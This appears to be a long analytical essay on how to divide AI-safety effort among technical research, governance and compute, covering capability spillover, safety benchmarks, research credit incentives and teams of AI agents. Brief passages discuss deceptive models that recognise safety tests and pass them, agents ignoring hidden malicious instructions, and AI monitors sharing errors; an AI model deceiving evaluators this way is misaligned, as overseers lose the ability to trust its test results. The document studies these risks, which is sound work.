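| 8 | 2 | 86.4% | 15.8% |
| 6 | 4 | 82.8% | 25.4% |
| 5 | 5 | 80.7% | 27.5% |
| 4 | 6 | 78.2% | 27.7% |
| 2 | 8 | 72.5% | 20.5% |
| 0 | 10 | 65.1% | 0% |

If success in either technical work or governance is enough, all ten teams should do technical work, because each technical team cuts the chance of total failure by a fifth and each governance team cuts it by only a tenth. If both must succeed, four teams should do technical work and six should work on governance, where progress is slower.

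This happens because the two chances multiply, so a team does the most good where it raises a chance by the largest proportion, even if it would add more percentage points elsewhere. A fifth technical team would add 8.2 points to the technical chance, a proportional rise of 13.9%. The sixth governance team adds only 5.9 points to the governance chance, but that is a proportional rise of 14.4%.

Researchers who don't know whether success requires both technical work and governance, or only one of them, should probably divide their effort between the two. An even split lowers the chance of success by about nine percentage points if either would have been enough, but putting everyone on technical work leaves no chance if both are necessary.

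There are also cases in between. Suppose companies might adopt a working safety method without any rules, and governance matters only if they don't.

| Chance that companies adopt the method without rules | Best division (technical–governance) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4–6 | 27.7% |
| 25% | 6–4 | 37.5% |
| 50% | 7–3 | 50.2% |
| 80% | 10–0 | 71.4% |

Governance should get no teams only if the chance of voluntary adoption is above about 76%.

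### Which case describes AI safety

The best argument that technical work could be enough is that companies want products that do what customers ask, so they will adopt a safety method if it also improves the product. They have less reason to adopt one that makes a model slower or delays its release, especially if a competitor is close behind.

Governance alone could be enough if it stopped everyone from building dangerous systems. Three of the experts McLean interviewed in 2023 and early 2024 wanted to slow AI development. One expert, Holly Elmore, favoured emergency powers that would let governments shut down the data centres running a dangerous model. But a temporary pause only helps if somebody uses the time for technical work that makes AI safer.

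Other experts described plans that need both technical work and regulation. When asked how the field might prevent a catastrophe, eight stressed technical solutions and seven stressed regulation. The most common regulatory proposal was to require new models to pass safety tests before release, and five of the eight who stressed technical solutions wanted better tests. Such a law would be useless without good tests, which companies could ignore if no law required them.

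Technical success might increase the need for governance. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a model that reliably follows instructions will also follow instructions from a terrorist. Whether a given technique raises this risk is an empirical question. The paper suggests that research on robustness may avoid the problem, and proposes looking for ways to prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone fine control over what a model does.

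The value of technical safety work can also depend on a developer's willingness to slow down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues this using a toy model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In the model, safety research extends the range of capabilities that a developer can handle safely, other research advances what its systems can do, and risk evaluation estimates how close those systems are to the edge of the safe range. A developer that will not slow down whatever the evaluation shows gets little from it. A large part of technical safety research is risk evaluation, so racing makes much of that research less valuable.

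The two kinds of work look more like complements, at least for methods that are costly for companies to adopt. When a method's benefits to the company cover its costs, technical success may be enough. The field now has roughly 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff, which is close to the even split that does fairly well in both cases in the example. This only weakly supports the present division, because nobody knows the real chances of success on either side.

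Some work may help with both technical research and governance. Suppose one of the ten teams builds tests that count fully as both. If success requires both kinds of work, the best division of teams then has a 31.5% chance of success, compared with 27.7% when no team's work counts as both.

### What counts as work close to capabilities

Much technical safety research also makes AI systems more powerful or useful. In training from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. This makes the model less likely to insult users and also makes it a better product. Evaluations find dangerous abilities, but they also show developers where a model is weak. Interpretability research can reveal a model's hidden goals, and might also show someone how to design a better model. More efficient ways of running models make it cheaper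 to have one AI system monitor another, but also make other uses of those models cheaper.

Even forecasting has this problem. One respondent to *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists about research on AI reliability and security, worried that work on predicting when new abilities will emerge might enable dual-use advances that cancel out its safety benefits.

Capability spillover is the degree to which safety research speeds up capabilities. Some researchers think spillover is a good reason to avoid the work that causes it, because dangerous systems will arrive sooner. Others think companies adopt safety methods because the methods are useful.

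McLean asked the experts whether their favourite research might speed up capabilities. Several objected to the question, saying that nearly all useful safety research could do so and that the alternative was to do none. Ajeya Cotra supported work that adds a lot of understanding even if it speeds up capabilities, but opposed work that adds raw power without any understanding or control. Richard Ngo made a similar distinction between engineering, where the goal is to build the most powerful system as fast as possible, and science, where the goal is to predict how the next system will behave.

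### The dispute over human feedback

The best-known argument about spillovers concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, and defended that work in a 2023 forum post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

He argued that researchers could not study the method's deeper failures until somebody had made it work, and that more ambitious proposals, such as debate between AI systems, use the same ingredients. He expected safety researchers to cause only a small part of the progress in capabilities, because they were few and were not trying to speed it up. He thought somebody else would have developed the method anyway, and that holding it back would make people underestimate what AI systems could do, so that progress would be slower at first and more abrupt later.

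One commenter estimated that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as $10 billion of investment would, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Christiano pointed out that $10 billion was 2–5% of the commenter's own estimate of total AI investment ($200–500 billion). He guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. The commenter thought the $10 billion would speed up powerful AI three to five times as much as the same amount of other investment in the field.

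They also disagreed about how much RLHF had contributed. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good dialogue instead. The commenter cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which seemed to have been trained that way and which he thought behaved too badly to be a viable product. But his argument relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

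Another reader argued that if somebody else would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did neither good nor harm. The reply was that doing something sooner still matters. This is right, but it applies to both the benefit and the harm. If safety researchers brought RLHF forward by a year, they deserve credit for an extra year of safety research and responsibility for an extra year of use in commercial products. So it is inconsistent to discount the harm because the method was inevitable and still count the full benefit.

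A rough calculation shows how much a safety project must help to justify speeding up capabilities. Suppose a field has the same chance of solving alignment every month, and would take ten years on average. If dangerous systems are ten years away, the field has a 63% chance of finishing in time. A project that brings those systems four weeks closer lowers this chance by about 0.3 percentage points, so it is worth doing only if it raises the chance by more than that in other ways. If dangerous systems are two years away, the field has only an 18% chance, and losing four weeks lowers it by about 0.6 points.

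By this calculation, a spillover does more harm when time is short. But Christiano expected most effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous. If he is right, losing a week early on does less harm than the example implies, provided the last few months don't get shorter.

### What researchers have measured

The argument about RLHF relied almost entirely on guesses. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to provide data by checking whether models that score well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones.

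They collected the scores of 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. To measure capability, they calculated from these scores the single scale on which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the rankings agreed, with 100% meaning identical rankings.

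MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers fit human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, had a 62.1% correlation. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so by this measure the two alignment benchmarks were hardly distinct from capability tests. Ren and colleagues warned that companies could present ordinary capability improvements as safety progress, a practice they called safetywashing.

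Their results do not measure spillover, which is whether safety research makes models more capable. A high correlation shows that more capable models do better on a safety test. Research on that test might still add a lot to capability or nothing, whether the correlation is high or low. Both alignment benchmarks measure which answers people like, so they provide little evidence about how a model would behave when nobody is supervising it.

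This distinction matters when people use the correlation to decide what to fund. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes charging AI companies a fee for help in sharing resources and spending the fees on alignment research. In the model, a share ρ of this money speeds up capabilities and the remaining 1 − ρ speeds up safety. If ρ is too high, more funding makes the race more dangerous. This is plausible in principle, but Kapelko treats ρ as a correlation of the kind Ren and colleagues calculated, which can't show how the effects of research funding divide between capabilities and safety. On that interpretation, nearly four-fifths of the money spent on improving MT-Bench scores would speed up capabilities.

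Newer evidence gives some reason to think that safety research can improve safety in ways that general progress does not. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, concludes that capability and safety gains are only partly correlated. An agent that gets better at using tools does not necessarily get better at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in a document. Safety fine-tuning reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general improvements in capability would predict. However, the review does not estimate how much such fine-tuning improves capabilities.

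Measuring spillover directly would require comparing the capabilities of similar models trained with and without a safety method. This comparison would still miss the effects people argued about with ChatGPT, such as new investment and a faster race.

### Dividing a company's computing power

AI companies face a similar problem with computing power, or compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. More compute for safety means less for capability research or customers. The model covers the period from when AI can automate coding to when it surpasses the best human experts.

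Many of the starting numbers come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, or are Gan's own assumptions:

- The company begins with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers.
- Its compute doubles every six months.
- With these shares, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of control over AI.
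- Half of the danger comes from time spent with powerful systems, and half from each step up in capability.
- What the company learns about safety reduces all later danger by the same proportion. Doubling the compute for safety speeds up this learning by only about a fifth.

A regulator wants to reduce the risk without depriving customers of more than 11.5% of the service they would have received during the period. It can delay each level of capability by at most 12 months.

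If the regulator takes compute only from customers and keeps the shares constant, safety research can have 14.8% of the total, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If the regulator can also vary the shares over time, the chance falls to 51%. The company then starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and reduces this to 5% by halfway along the scale of capability. This early emphasis helps because knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger ahead, and customers lose less while the company's models are less useful. If the initial risk is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach reduces it to 14%.

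Taking compute from capability research as well as from customers improves these results by less than one percentage point. Where the regulator should take compute from depends on how much of the company's compute customers could use when capability research ends. If they could use more than 63.5%, they benefit from that research finishing early, so the regulator should take compute only from customers. If they could use less, it should take some from capability research too.

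The answer also changes if the company already spends most of its compute on research, because taking a little away then causes less delay. When research has more than 64% of the compute, the company should take some away from it, however much customers could use. Gan calculates from Anthropic's published accounts that at least 73% of its spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. If research's share were that high, extra compute for safety should come from capability research, but the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the true share could be below 64%.

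Gan also considers 13 possibilities for how safety research works. In three of them, each unit of compute spent on safety also advances capabilities as much as a fifth of a unit spent on capability research. With 14.5% of compute in safety, this spillover ends the period about six days sooner and raises the chance of catastrophe from 58.1% to 58.7%.

A regulator who knew about the spillover could lower the risk to about 53%. Customers would get better models sooner, so the regulator could move more compute from serving them to safety without exceeding the limit on lost service. Spillovers are therefore almost useful in this model, but it has only one company. In a real race, rivals could copy the advance, so spillovers would probably do more harm.

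The size of the benefit depends mainly on how productive safety research is. Gan set this productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. With half that productivity and the same underlying dangers, the risk would begin at 93.5%, and the rule with constant shares would reduce it only to 88.4%. As Gan notes in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes.

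The model's results also cannot be used to decide how many people should work on governance. They depend on there being a regulator that can see how a company uses its compute and can enforce a division of it. Governance researchers would have to bring this about before the rule could work.

### When one kind of work has to come first

The ten-team example leaves out the order of the work. Suppose a safety method takes three years to develop. A government needs two years to create a regulator with the right powers, and one more to write a standard based on the method. If the government starts when the method is ready, the rules take effect after six years. If it creates the regulator while researchers develop the method, the rules take effect after four. Only the second plan would meet a five-year deadline.

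Creating the regulator early is a gamble, because the method may never work. If success is worth 100 and creating the regulator costs 10, the gamble is worth taking when the method has more than a 10% chance of working. If the deadline were seven years away, the government could wait for the method and spend nothing if it failed.

Governance work has to come first when technical work depends on it. *Against racing to AGI* gives the example of capability restraint. If companies develop AI twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of models for safety research before the next one replaces it. Laws that slow development and rules that give outside researchers access to a company's models have to be in force before that time is lost.

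Slowing capability research also exposes people to dangerous systems for longer, though. In Gan's model, halving the share of compute for capability research delays the end of the period by about four months, and safety researchers learn more in that time. With Gan's assumptions, the extra learning outweighs the extra exposure. But if safety research were less than about 16% as productive as assumed, slowing capability research would increase the risk. The case for restraint therefore depends partly on how well technical researchers would use the time.

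When regulators can't yet tell who is complying with a detailed rule, the rule has to wait until technical research gives them a way to check. A law that requires a test for deception may do harm if models can recognise the test, because deceptive models could pass it and look safe. Rules on how companies divide their compute have a similar problem. Computing providers can see whether a customer is training or running a model, but they have much more difficulty telling safety research from capability research. Governance researchers can still work on general powers, reporting duties and access to models, and leave the technical details to a regulator who can change them later.

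Gan's result favours doing technical safety research early, but *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites an argument by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that safety researchers can get much more done with current models than with those of a few years earlier. If productivity keeps rising, more of the work should wait. In Gan's model, safety's share of compute could rise relative to customers' share only if productivity more than tripled during the 18 months.

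### How funders and institutes explain their choices

Funders and companies publish more about what they pay for than about why they divide their money as they do. In April 2025 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, asked for proposals to improve capability evaluations. According to *Expert Survey*, its interests included whether existing measures can predict new abilities. The request shows that it was willing to fund work close to capabilities, but not how it weighed that work against alignment theory or policy. Public lists of research priorities have the same limitation if they name important topics without dividing a budget among them.

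In 2023 OpenAI promised to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then for aligning superintelligent AI over four years. Anthropic estimated from rough labels that safety used about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026. That may be lower than Gan's model assumes, since its starting allocation gives safety about 9% of research compute. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed that at least a third of spending on AI research and development should go to safety and ethical use.

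Companies' explanations of how they divide effort are mostly about pace. Anthropic says in its registration statement, a document for investors, that it has delayed some releases so that safety measures could keep up with capabilities. It also calls itself "first and foremost a research lab" and says it plans its compute as a single pool. Amodei argued in 2026 that developers should slow down and spend the extra time on safety research, so he treats slowing down and technical work as complements.

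Governments have not settled how to divide the effort either. In the White House accord of September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models and to let independent auditors assess their controls. As Gan points out, the accord does not specify how much compute should go to safety research, or whether that compute should come from customers or from capability research.

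## Ways to coordinate researchers, and teams of AI agents

Funders, employers and publishers can change what AI-safety researchers get credit for, what they know about one another's work, and how easily a group can move together, although nobody can order researchers to work where a planner would put them.

### Credit for being first

Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets the credit, and someone who was a week behind may get nothing. Strevens (2003) argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* that this rule helps to divide scientists efficiently among research programmes. It rewards results instead of effort or talent, and it gives no reward for second discoveries, which usually bring society little extra benefit.

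The two halves of the rule can have opposite effects. Suppose Kitcher's 20 chemists choose between crystallography, with a ceiling of 50%, and model-building, with a ceiling of 30%, and the methods succeed or fail independently. If both succeed, each is equally likely to have succeeded first. When a method earns credit, everyone using it has an equal chance of receiving that credit.

| What earns credit | Division (crystallography–models) | Chance of success |
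|---|---|---|
| Effort, so everyone uses the better method | 20–0 | 43.2% |
| Any success | 16–4 | 45.8% |
| Only the first success | 19–1 | 44.2% |
| (A planner assigns the chemists) | 14–6 | 46.1% |

Four chemists move to the neglected method, model-building, when they are paid for results. Three of them move back if only the first result is paid for, because a model-builder then earns nothing if the crystallographers finish before her.

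With other numbers, the second half of the rule, which credits only the first success, helps. Suppose 40 researchers choose between a slow method with a ceiling of 90% (k is 0.05) and a quick method with a ceiling of 30% (k is 0.5). If every success earns credit, 12 people choose the quick method and the field has a 77.4% chance of success. If only the first success earns credit, 9 people choose the quick method and the chance is 79.5%. A planner would assign 4 people to it, giving a chance of 81.6%. So the priority rule is most useful when an easy approach of limited promise is attracting too many people, which Wentworth thinks has happened in AI safety.

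Strevens returned to the subject in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), which examines ways the priority rule might fail to steer scientists towards the right work. The rule gives the second team no credit, so it doesn't reward replication. A field that needs second tests of its safety methods has to reward them separately.

### Unequal credit

Kleinberg and Oren showed in 2011 that allocating credit in ways that look unfair can improve the division of labour. In their model, researchers choose among problems that differ in importance and difficulty. If the credit for a problem matches its importance and is split equally among everyone who solves it, researchers generally divide themselves badly among the problems.

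In an invented example, a senior and a junior researcher each have a 50% chance of solving whichever of two problems they work on, one worth 10 and the other worth 6. If both work on the better problem, each expects 3.75 in credit. Either would expect only 3 by switching to the other problem, so both stay, and the expected total is 7.5 instead of the 8 they would produce by splitting up.

One remedy is to give the lesser problem more credit than it deserves. If the credit is above 7.5, one of the researchers will move to it. The other is to give the senior researcher all the credit whenever both succeed. The junior researcher then expects only 2.5 on the better problem, so she moves to the lesser one. This works because she gets credit on the better problem only when the senior researcher fails, which is the only time her work there makes a difference. Kleinberg and Oren proved that a steep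 enough ranking of equally able researchers gives everyone a similar incentive and leads them to the best division of labour.

Credit is already unequal in practice. In the protein races Hill and Stein studied, well-known laboratories got a larger share of the citations when they won than obscure ones did. But unequal credit can drive researchers out of the field. In the example, it lowers the junior researcher's expected credit from 3.75 to 3. If she could get 3.5 elsewhere, she would leave, and the expected total would drop to 5. Over-rewarding work on neglected problems avoids this, but somebody has to decide what each problem is worth, and AI-safety researchers disagree about that.

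According to Bergstrom and colleagues, Kleinberg and Oren also found classes of cases in which a credit system has too few adjustable parts to bring about the best division of labour. This can happen when researchers differ in skill. Suppose two problems are equally valuable, and a senior researcher has a 90% chance of solving the first and a 45% chance of solving the second, while a junior researcher's chances are 50% and 10%. The best division is for the senior researcher to take the first problem and the junior researcher the second.

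If the two researchers share credit equally when both succeed, the junior researcher will take the second problem only if it earns at least 2.75 times as much credit as the first. But the senior researcher will join her there once it earns more than about 2.1 times as much, so no choice of credit for the two problems will keep them working on separate ones. Giving the senior researcher first claim on the credit would still keep them separate, but it would again leave the junior researcher with less credit.

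### Reporting dead ends

When only success earns credit, a team that fails has little reason to tell its rivals. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two firms that start on a line of research that may be a dead end. A success is public, but a firm that discovers a dead end can keep quiet and switch to a safer, less valuable line.

A team that hides a dead end leaves its rival wasting time on something that cannot work. Suppose the safer line of research is worth 10 to whichever team finishes it first. The team that hides its dead end works on the safer line alone for a year, with a 60% chance of finishing. If it hasn't finished by then, it and its rival are equally likely to finish first, so its expected payoff is 8. If it had reported the dead end, both teams would have started the safer line together, and its expected payoff would have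 been 5. It would therefore need a payment of more than 3 to report.

The second kind of waste occurs when rivals hide their failures, because a team may then take their silence as evidence of failure and abandon a good approach. Suppose a risky approach has a 50% chance of being workable, and a rival has a 60% chance of finding out within a year whether it is. If the rival would publish a success but hide a dead end, a year of silence lowers the chance that the approach is workable to 29%. If the rival would report a dead end too, silence would mean only that it had found nothing yet, and the chance would still be 50%.

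Akcigit and Liu found that only the slower of two firms ever switches too early. This makes sense because its rival is faster, so the rival's silence is stronger evidence of a dead end. They also found that a firm gains nothing by hiding a dead end if the safe line is worthless, but prefers to hide it if the safe line has any value.

The proposed remedy is a third party that collects regular payments from both firms and rewards whichever one reports a dead end. In the model, if the scheme is well designed, both firms join, report dead ends at once and make the choices a planner would make.

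Such a scheme would be harder to run in AI safety. In the model, a firm that finds a dead end knows that the approach cannot work, but a team that fails to detect deception from an AI model's internal activity may only have looked in the wrong place. The fund would have to distinguish thorough failures from careless ones, or people would collect payments for approaches they had barely tried. Quick reports can also do damage if everyone gives up after a few unlucky results, as in Zollman's simulations. A useful report would therefore list what the team tried, how often and on which AI models, so that others can judge whether the whole approach fails or only that version of it.

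Akcigit and Liu illustrate the benefits of openness with the Polymath Project, in which 27 mathematicians worked on a hard problem in public. They made more than 800 comments and solved a more general version of the problem in 37 days. Andrew Wiles, by contrast, worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret for eight years. But two famous cases are not enough to establish how much openness helps in general, and safety researchers often can't check for themselves whether an idea has failed, as mathematicians usually can.

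### Publishing partial results

Sharing successes early can also have drawbacks. Bergstrom and colleagues give an example in which two microbiologists, Daniela and Elton, want to know how a bacterium spread from songbirds to ducks and geese. They have to find the mutations first and then work out how they act. Daniela has 10 units of scientific capital and Elton has 6. The first stage takes 1 unit to start and brings the winner 60 in credit, while the second takes 6 units and brings 30.

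If Daniela and Elton publish the first stage separately, both work on it. Elton then drops out, because he would lose 0.375 on average by entering the second stage, and Daniela finishes alone. If they can publish only a complete solution, Elton benefits from working on both stages. Bergstrom and colleagues put social welfare at 51.03 when partial results are published and 55.28 when they are not, and conclude that publishing partial results can be harmful.

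The numbers they give for the example do not produce these totals. The table recalculates the two cases from those numbers, with a solution worth 100 to society per unit of time and a discount rate of 0.5. It adds a third case in which a funder gives Elton a grant of 0.4 towards the second stage.

| | Publish each stage | Publish only at the end | Publish each stage, with the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
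| Expected time to a solution | 2.44 | 2.31 | 1.88 |
| Discounted benefit | 77.8 | 78.8 | 92.7 |
| Ordinary work given up | 16.0 | 19.4 | 17.2 |
| Starting costs | 8.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Social welfare (before rounding) | 53.8 | 45.5 | 61.5 |

Publishing each stage delays the solution slightly, as Bergstrom and colleagues argue, because Elton leaves the hard part to Daniela. But it also avoids duplicated work, which outweighs the delay. Secrecy would give higher welfare than publication without the grant only if the solution were worth more than about 900 per unit of time instead of 100. Publishing with the small grant is better than either, since it keeps Elton working on the hard part and lets both of them build on the first result.

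A funder could do the same in AI safety. If somebody publishes a promising way to detect deception, the next step may be the slow work of making it reliable on other models. Weaker teams might leave that work to the team that published first, but a modest grant could keep a second team on it.

Whether researchers publish early also depends on how much credit they get for it. In Bergstrom and colleagues' model, scientists are more willing to publish a partial result when it is valuable or easy to reach, and when they face strong competitors. In this example, Daniela will certainly publish the first stage at once if it earns her at least 25. A conference that gives little credit for partial results may encourage researchers to hold them back.

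### Laboratory directors

Even with better credit and information, researchers may not move to an approach that needs a critical mass of researchers. Kitcher thought "a certain amount of local autocracy" could help, because when a laboratory director changes method, the graduate students change too.

Suppose, in the example of the 20 chemists, that each method needs eight people to reach its ceiling. If all 20 are doing crystallography, each has a 2.5% chance of winning the prize. A lone model-builder would have a 1.3% chance and each member of a pair 2.3%, so neither one chemist nor two would switch. If three switched together, each would have a 3.2% chance. Others would then gain by following, until there were 13 crystallographers and 7 model-builders. A laboratory of three switching together is therefore enough to raise the field's chance of success from 50% to 78.7%, close to the best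 possible 80%.

A director's self-interest will not always produce the split a planner would choose. If each method needs 15 people, the planner would move eight chemists to model-building. Each of those eight would have only a 2.1% chance of the prize, compared with 2.5% if everyone stayed. Moving a group of any other size would give each member at most a 2.25% chance. The director would have to care about more than the prize, or a funder would have to compensate for the lower chance.

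More than half of technical AI safety organisations have five people or fewer. If a problem needs a larger team, several organisations might have to start working on it together, or a funder might have to pay for a new group that is large enough from the start.

When one director decides what everyone in a laboratory works on, that person's mistake misdirects the whole laboratory. A field with several laboratories whose directors disagree is therefore safer than one with a single large laboratory.

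### Funders' portfolios

A funder can see many teams at once, and can choose to pay for another attempt only where it adds more than it costs. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's account, unsolved problems have no owner, and a funder has some of the powers an owner would have. A funder can also pay a team to keep testing an unpopular approach after poor early results, when researchers who depend on quick success would leave.

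But when a field has several funders, they need to coordinate as well. In the earlier example where seven teams are best, suppose three teams are already at work. If three funders each notice the gap and separately pay for four more teams, the problem ends up with 15 teams, and its net value falls from 33.8 to 21.5. If one funder pays for the four teams and tells the others, the net value rises to 44.

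Funders who talk to one another avoid this mistake, but they may come to share opinions. They could exchange lists of what they have funded and still judge new proposals separately. Each funder would then know where the gaps are without hearing what the others think of the approaches that might fill them.

### Public priority lists

An agenda is meant to do for the whole field what a portfolio does for one funder. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is an agenda for AI security, which includes protecting models from theft and containing AI agents that might attack the systems they run on. At a workshop, fourteen experts from industry, government and civil society rated the importance of projects. Seven others estimated how much effort each project would take, and researchers searched public sources for existing work. The exercise covered 68 projects.

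Gekker and colleagues calculated cost-effectiveness as

average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The two rankings were very different. The project ranked most important was a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI systems, which scored 46.9 for importance but only 0.18 for cost-effectiveness. The project ranked most cost-effective was a public collection of security tools and training materials, which scored 2.29 for cost-effectiveness but only 8.8 for importance.

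In describing their method, Gekker and colleagues name two areas that made both top tens: protocols for auditing the security of AI companies, and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents. By their reported scores, however, only the auditing protocols made both, because the framework for agents ranked eleventh by importance. In the published lists, which they produced after merging several related projects, the two shared areas are information sharing and the framework for agents.

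The small overlap is a reason not to choose problems by importance alone, but it depends heavily on the formula. Dividing by the number of efforts assumes that everyone working on a project contributes an equal share of a fixed total, so it doesn't measure what one more team would add. If each team has an independent 20% chance of success, a fifth team adds 41% as much as the first did, but the formula gives 20%. A twentieth team adds 1.4% as much, but the formula gives 5%. In this case, the formula undervalues joining a project with a few teams and overvalues joining a crowded one.

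The importance scores are also uncertain. Gekker and colleagues converted ratings of 1 to 5 into scores of −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording of the scoring guide. One rating of 5 and nine of 3 therefore average 10.9, while ten ratings of 4 average 10. This helps unusual ideas with one strong supporter, but it makes the ranking sensitive to a single person's rating. The ten highest scores span less than 12 points, and with 14 raters the typical error in each score is about as large, so the order of those ten projects means very little.

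Three of the paper's 12 authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security tests and audits to AI laboratories, and the list recommends developing standards for both. The paper discloses this, and the organisers asked independent reviewers to look for bias. The search for existing efforts could also have made some areas look empty when they are not, because companies and governments do some security work in secret.

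A published list can itself cause crowding if everyone starts with the first item. The final agenda has 18 areas. If 18 new teams each pick one at random, about six areas will get nobody. If every team picks the first area, the other 17 will get nobody. Teams that announce their choices one after another can cover all 18, so a list works best with a public record of which team has taken which area.

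### Recording where people work

A record of projects or organisations still doesn't show how many people work on each. Suppose two areas look equally crowded because each has four projects, but 40 people work in the first and four in the second. With the curve used for the chemists and a ceiling of 50% in both areas, one more person would add 0.09 percentage points in the first and 3.2 in the second.

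The field could survey researchers about how they divide their working time. If 1,100 people each spent half an hour a month on this, it would take about as much time as three or four full-time jobs. That time would be well spent if it moved even a few people to much better work. Getting truthful and comparable answers would be harder. Companies may refuse to take part, and one of two people doing the same work may call it "interpretability" and the other "evaluation". The survey would need categories narrow enough to distinguish rival approaches. It should also ask what people plan to work on next, so that they don't all move to the same gap at once.

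### Teams of AI agents

A laboratory that runs many copies of one AI model avoids several of these difficulties. It can assign every copy to a problem, reassign hundreds at once, and record every dead end, and it doesn't need to divide credit among them. Labour also becomes much cheaper. But because the copies have had the same training, they may propose the same ideas and make the same mistakes.

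More attempts are worth running when each costs less, but fewer are when their outcomes are correlated. In the earlier example, each independent human team cost 5 and had a 20% chance of success, and the planner funded seven, for a 79% chance overall. Suppose an attempt by an AI agent has the same 20% chance but costs only 0.05. If the agents' attempts were independent, the laboratory should run 27 of them, for a 99.8% chance. Now suppose that all the copies choose the same approach, which has a 50% chance of being workable and, if it is, gives each copy a 40% chance of success. The laboratory should then run 12 copies, for a 49.9% chance, which is well below the 79% from seven independent human teams even though each attempt costs a hundredth as much.

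Starting in different directions can recover much of the loss. The table divides the same 12 attempts equally among several directions. Each direction depends on its own assumption, which has an independent 50% chance of being right.

| Starting directions | Attempts on each | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 49.9% |
| 2 | 6 | 72.6% |
| 3 | 4 | 82.0% |
| 4 | 3 | 86.3% |
| 6 | 2 | 90.1% |
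| 12 | 1 | 93.1% |

Additional approaches can be much less promising than the first and still be worth trying. If 12 copies are working on one approach, the last six together add only 2.2 percentage points. Moving those six to a second approach helps if that approach has more than about a 4.5% chance of being workable. Cheap labour strengthens the case for trying unlikely approaches, because extra copies eventually have little useful work left to do on the popular one.

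The research directions given to agents have to differ in what they assume. Twelve differently worded instructions that lead to the same experiment count as one direction. A laboratory can check for this by comparing the agents' plans before running anything, and then comparing their results on tasks with known answers. If agents with different plans fail on the same tasks, their plans differ only superficially.

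Some errors may affect every direction. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model has a flaw that ruins its work in every direction. Twelve directions then give a 74.5% chance of success, and no number of copies can raise it above 80%. If the agents have no further directions to try, a human team with an independent 20% chance of success would add 5.1 percentage points. That barely justifies the team's cost of 5, which is a hundred times the cost of a copy. A different AI model might add as much for less money, if its training differs enough that it doesn't share the flaw.

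Agents also make it harder to tell how crowded a problem is. A thousand copies of one model working on the same approach could look like a thousand attempts in a public record and discourage human researchers from joining, even though the copies may add little more than a dozen would. The record should list the model and the starting direction as well as the number of copies.

### When computing power and human review are scarce

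Besides an agent's labour, each attempt needs computing power to run experiments and a person to check the result. Suppose the computing power and the checking cost 1 each, so an attempt costs 2.05 altogether. The laboratory should now run five attempts instead of 12 on a single approach, or 11 instead of 27 with independent directions. If labour became ten times cheaper again, neither number would change. The opportunity cost of an attempt is then almost entirely the other experiments the laboratory could have run and the other results its staff could have checked.

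More attempts also produce more results that only look good. Suppose agents make 100 attempts, of which two solve the problem. An automatic test passes 90% of the real solutions and 5% of the rest. On average, 6.7 results pass, and only 27% of those are real. A person has to find out which are real, and in AI safety a mistake may lead people to trust an unsafe system.

Another copy of the model could do some of the checking, but it may share the errors that produced the bad results. If half of the false results come from shared errors, and the reviewing copy misses all of those and catches 90% of the others, real solutions rise to only 40% of the remaining results. A reviewer with independent errors that caught 90% of all the false results would raise that share to 79%.

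Kidd argued that the field lacked experienced people to lead research, and agents could add to the demand on their time. A laboratory with more agents than its staff can supervise might use some of them to make results easier to check, so that the same staff can check more. These agents could repeat an experiment on a second model, look for the simplest test that would prove a claim wrong, or reduce a long argument to steps that a person can verify.
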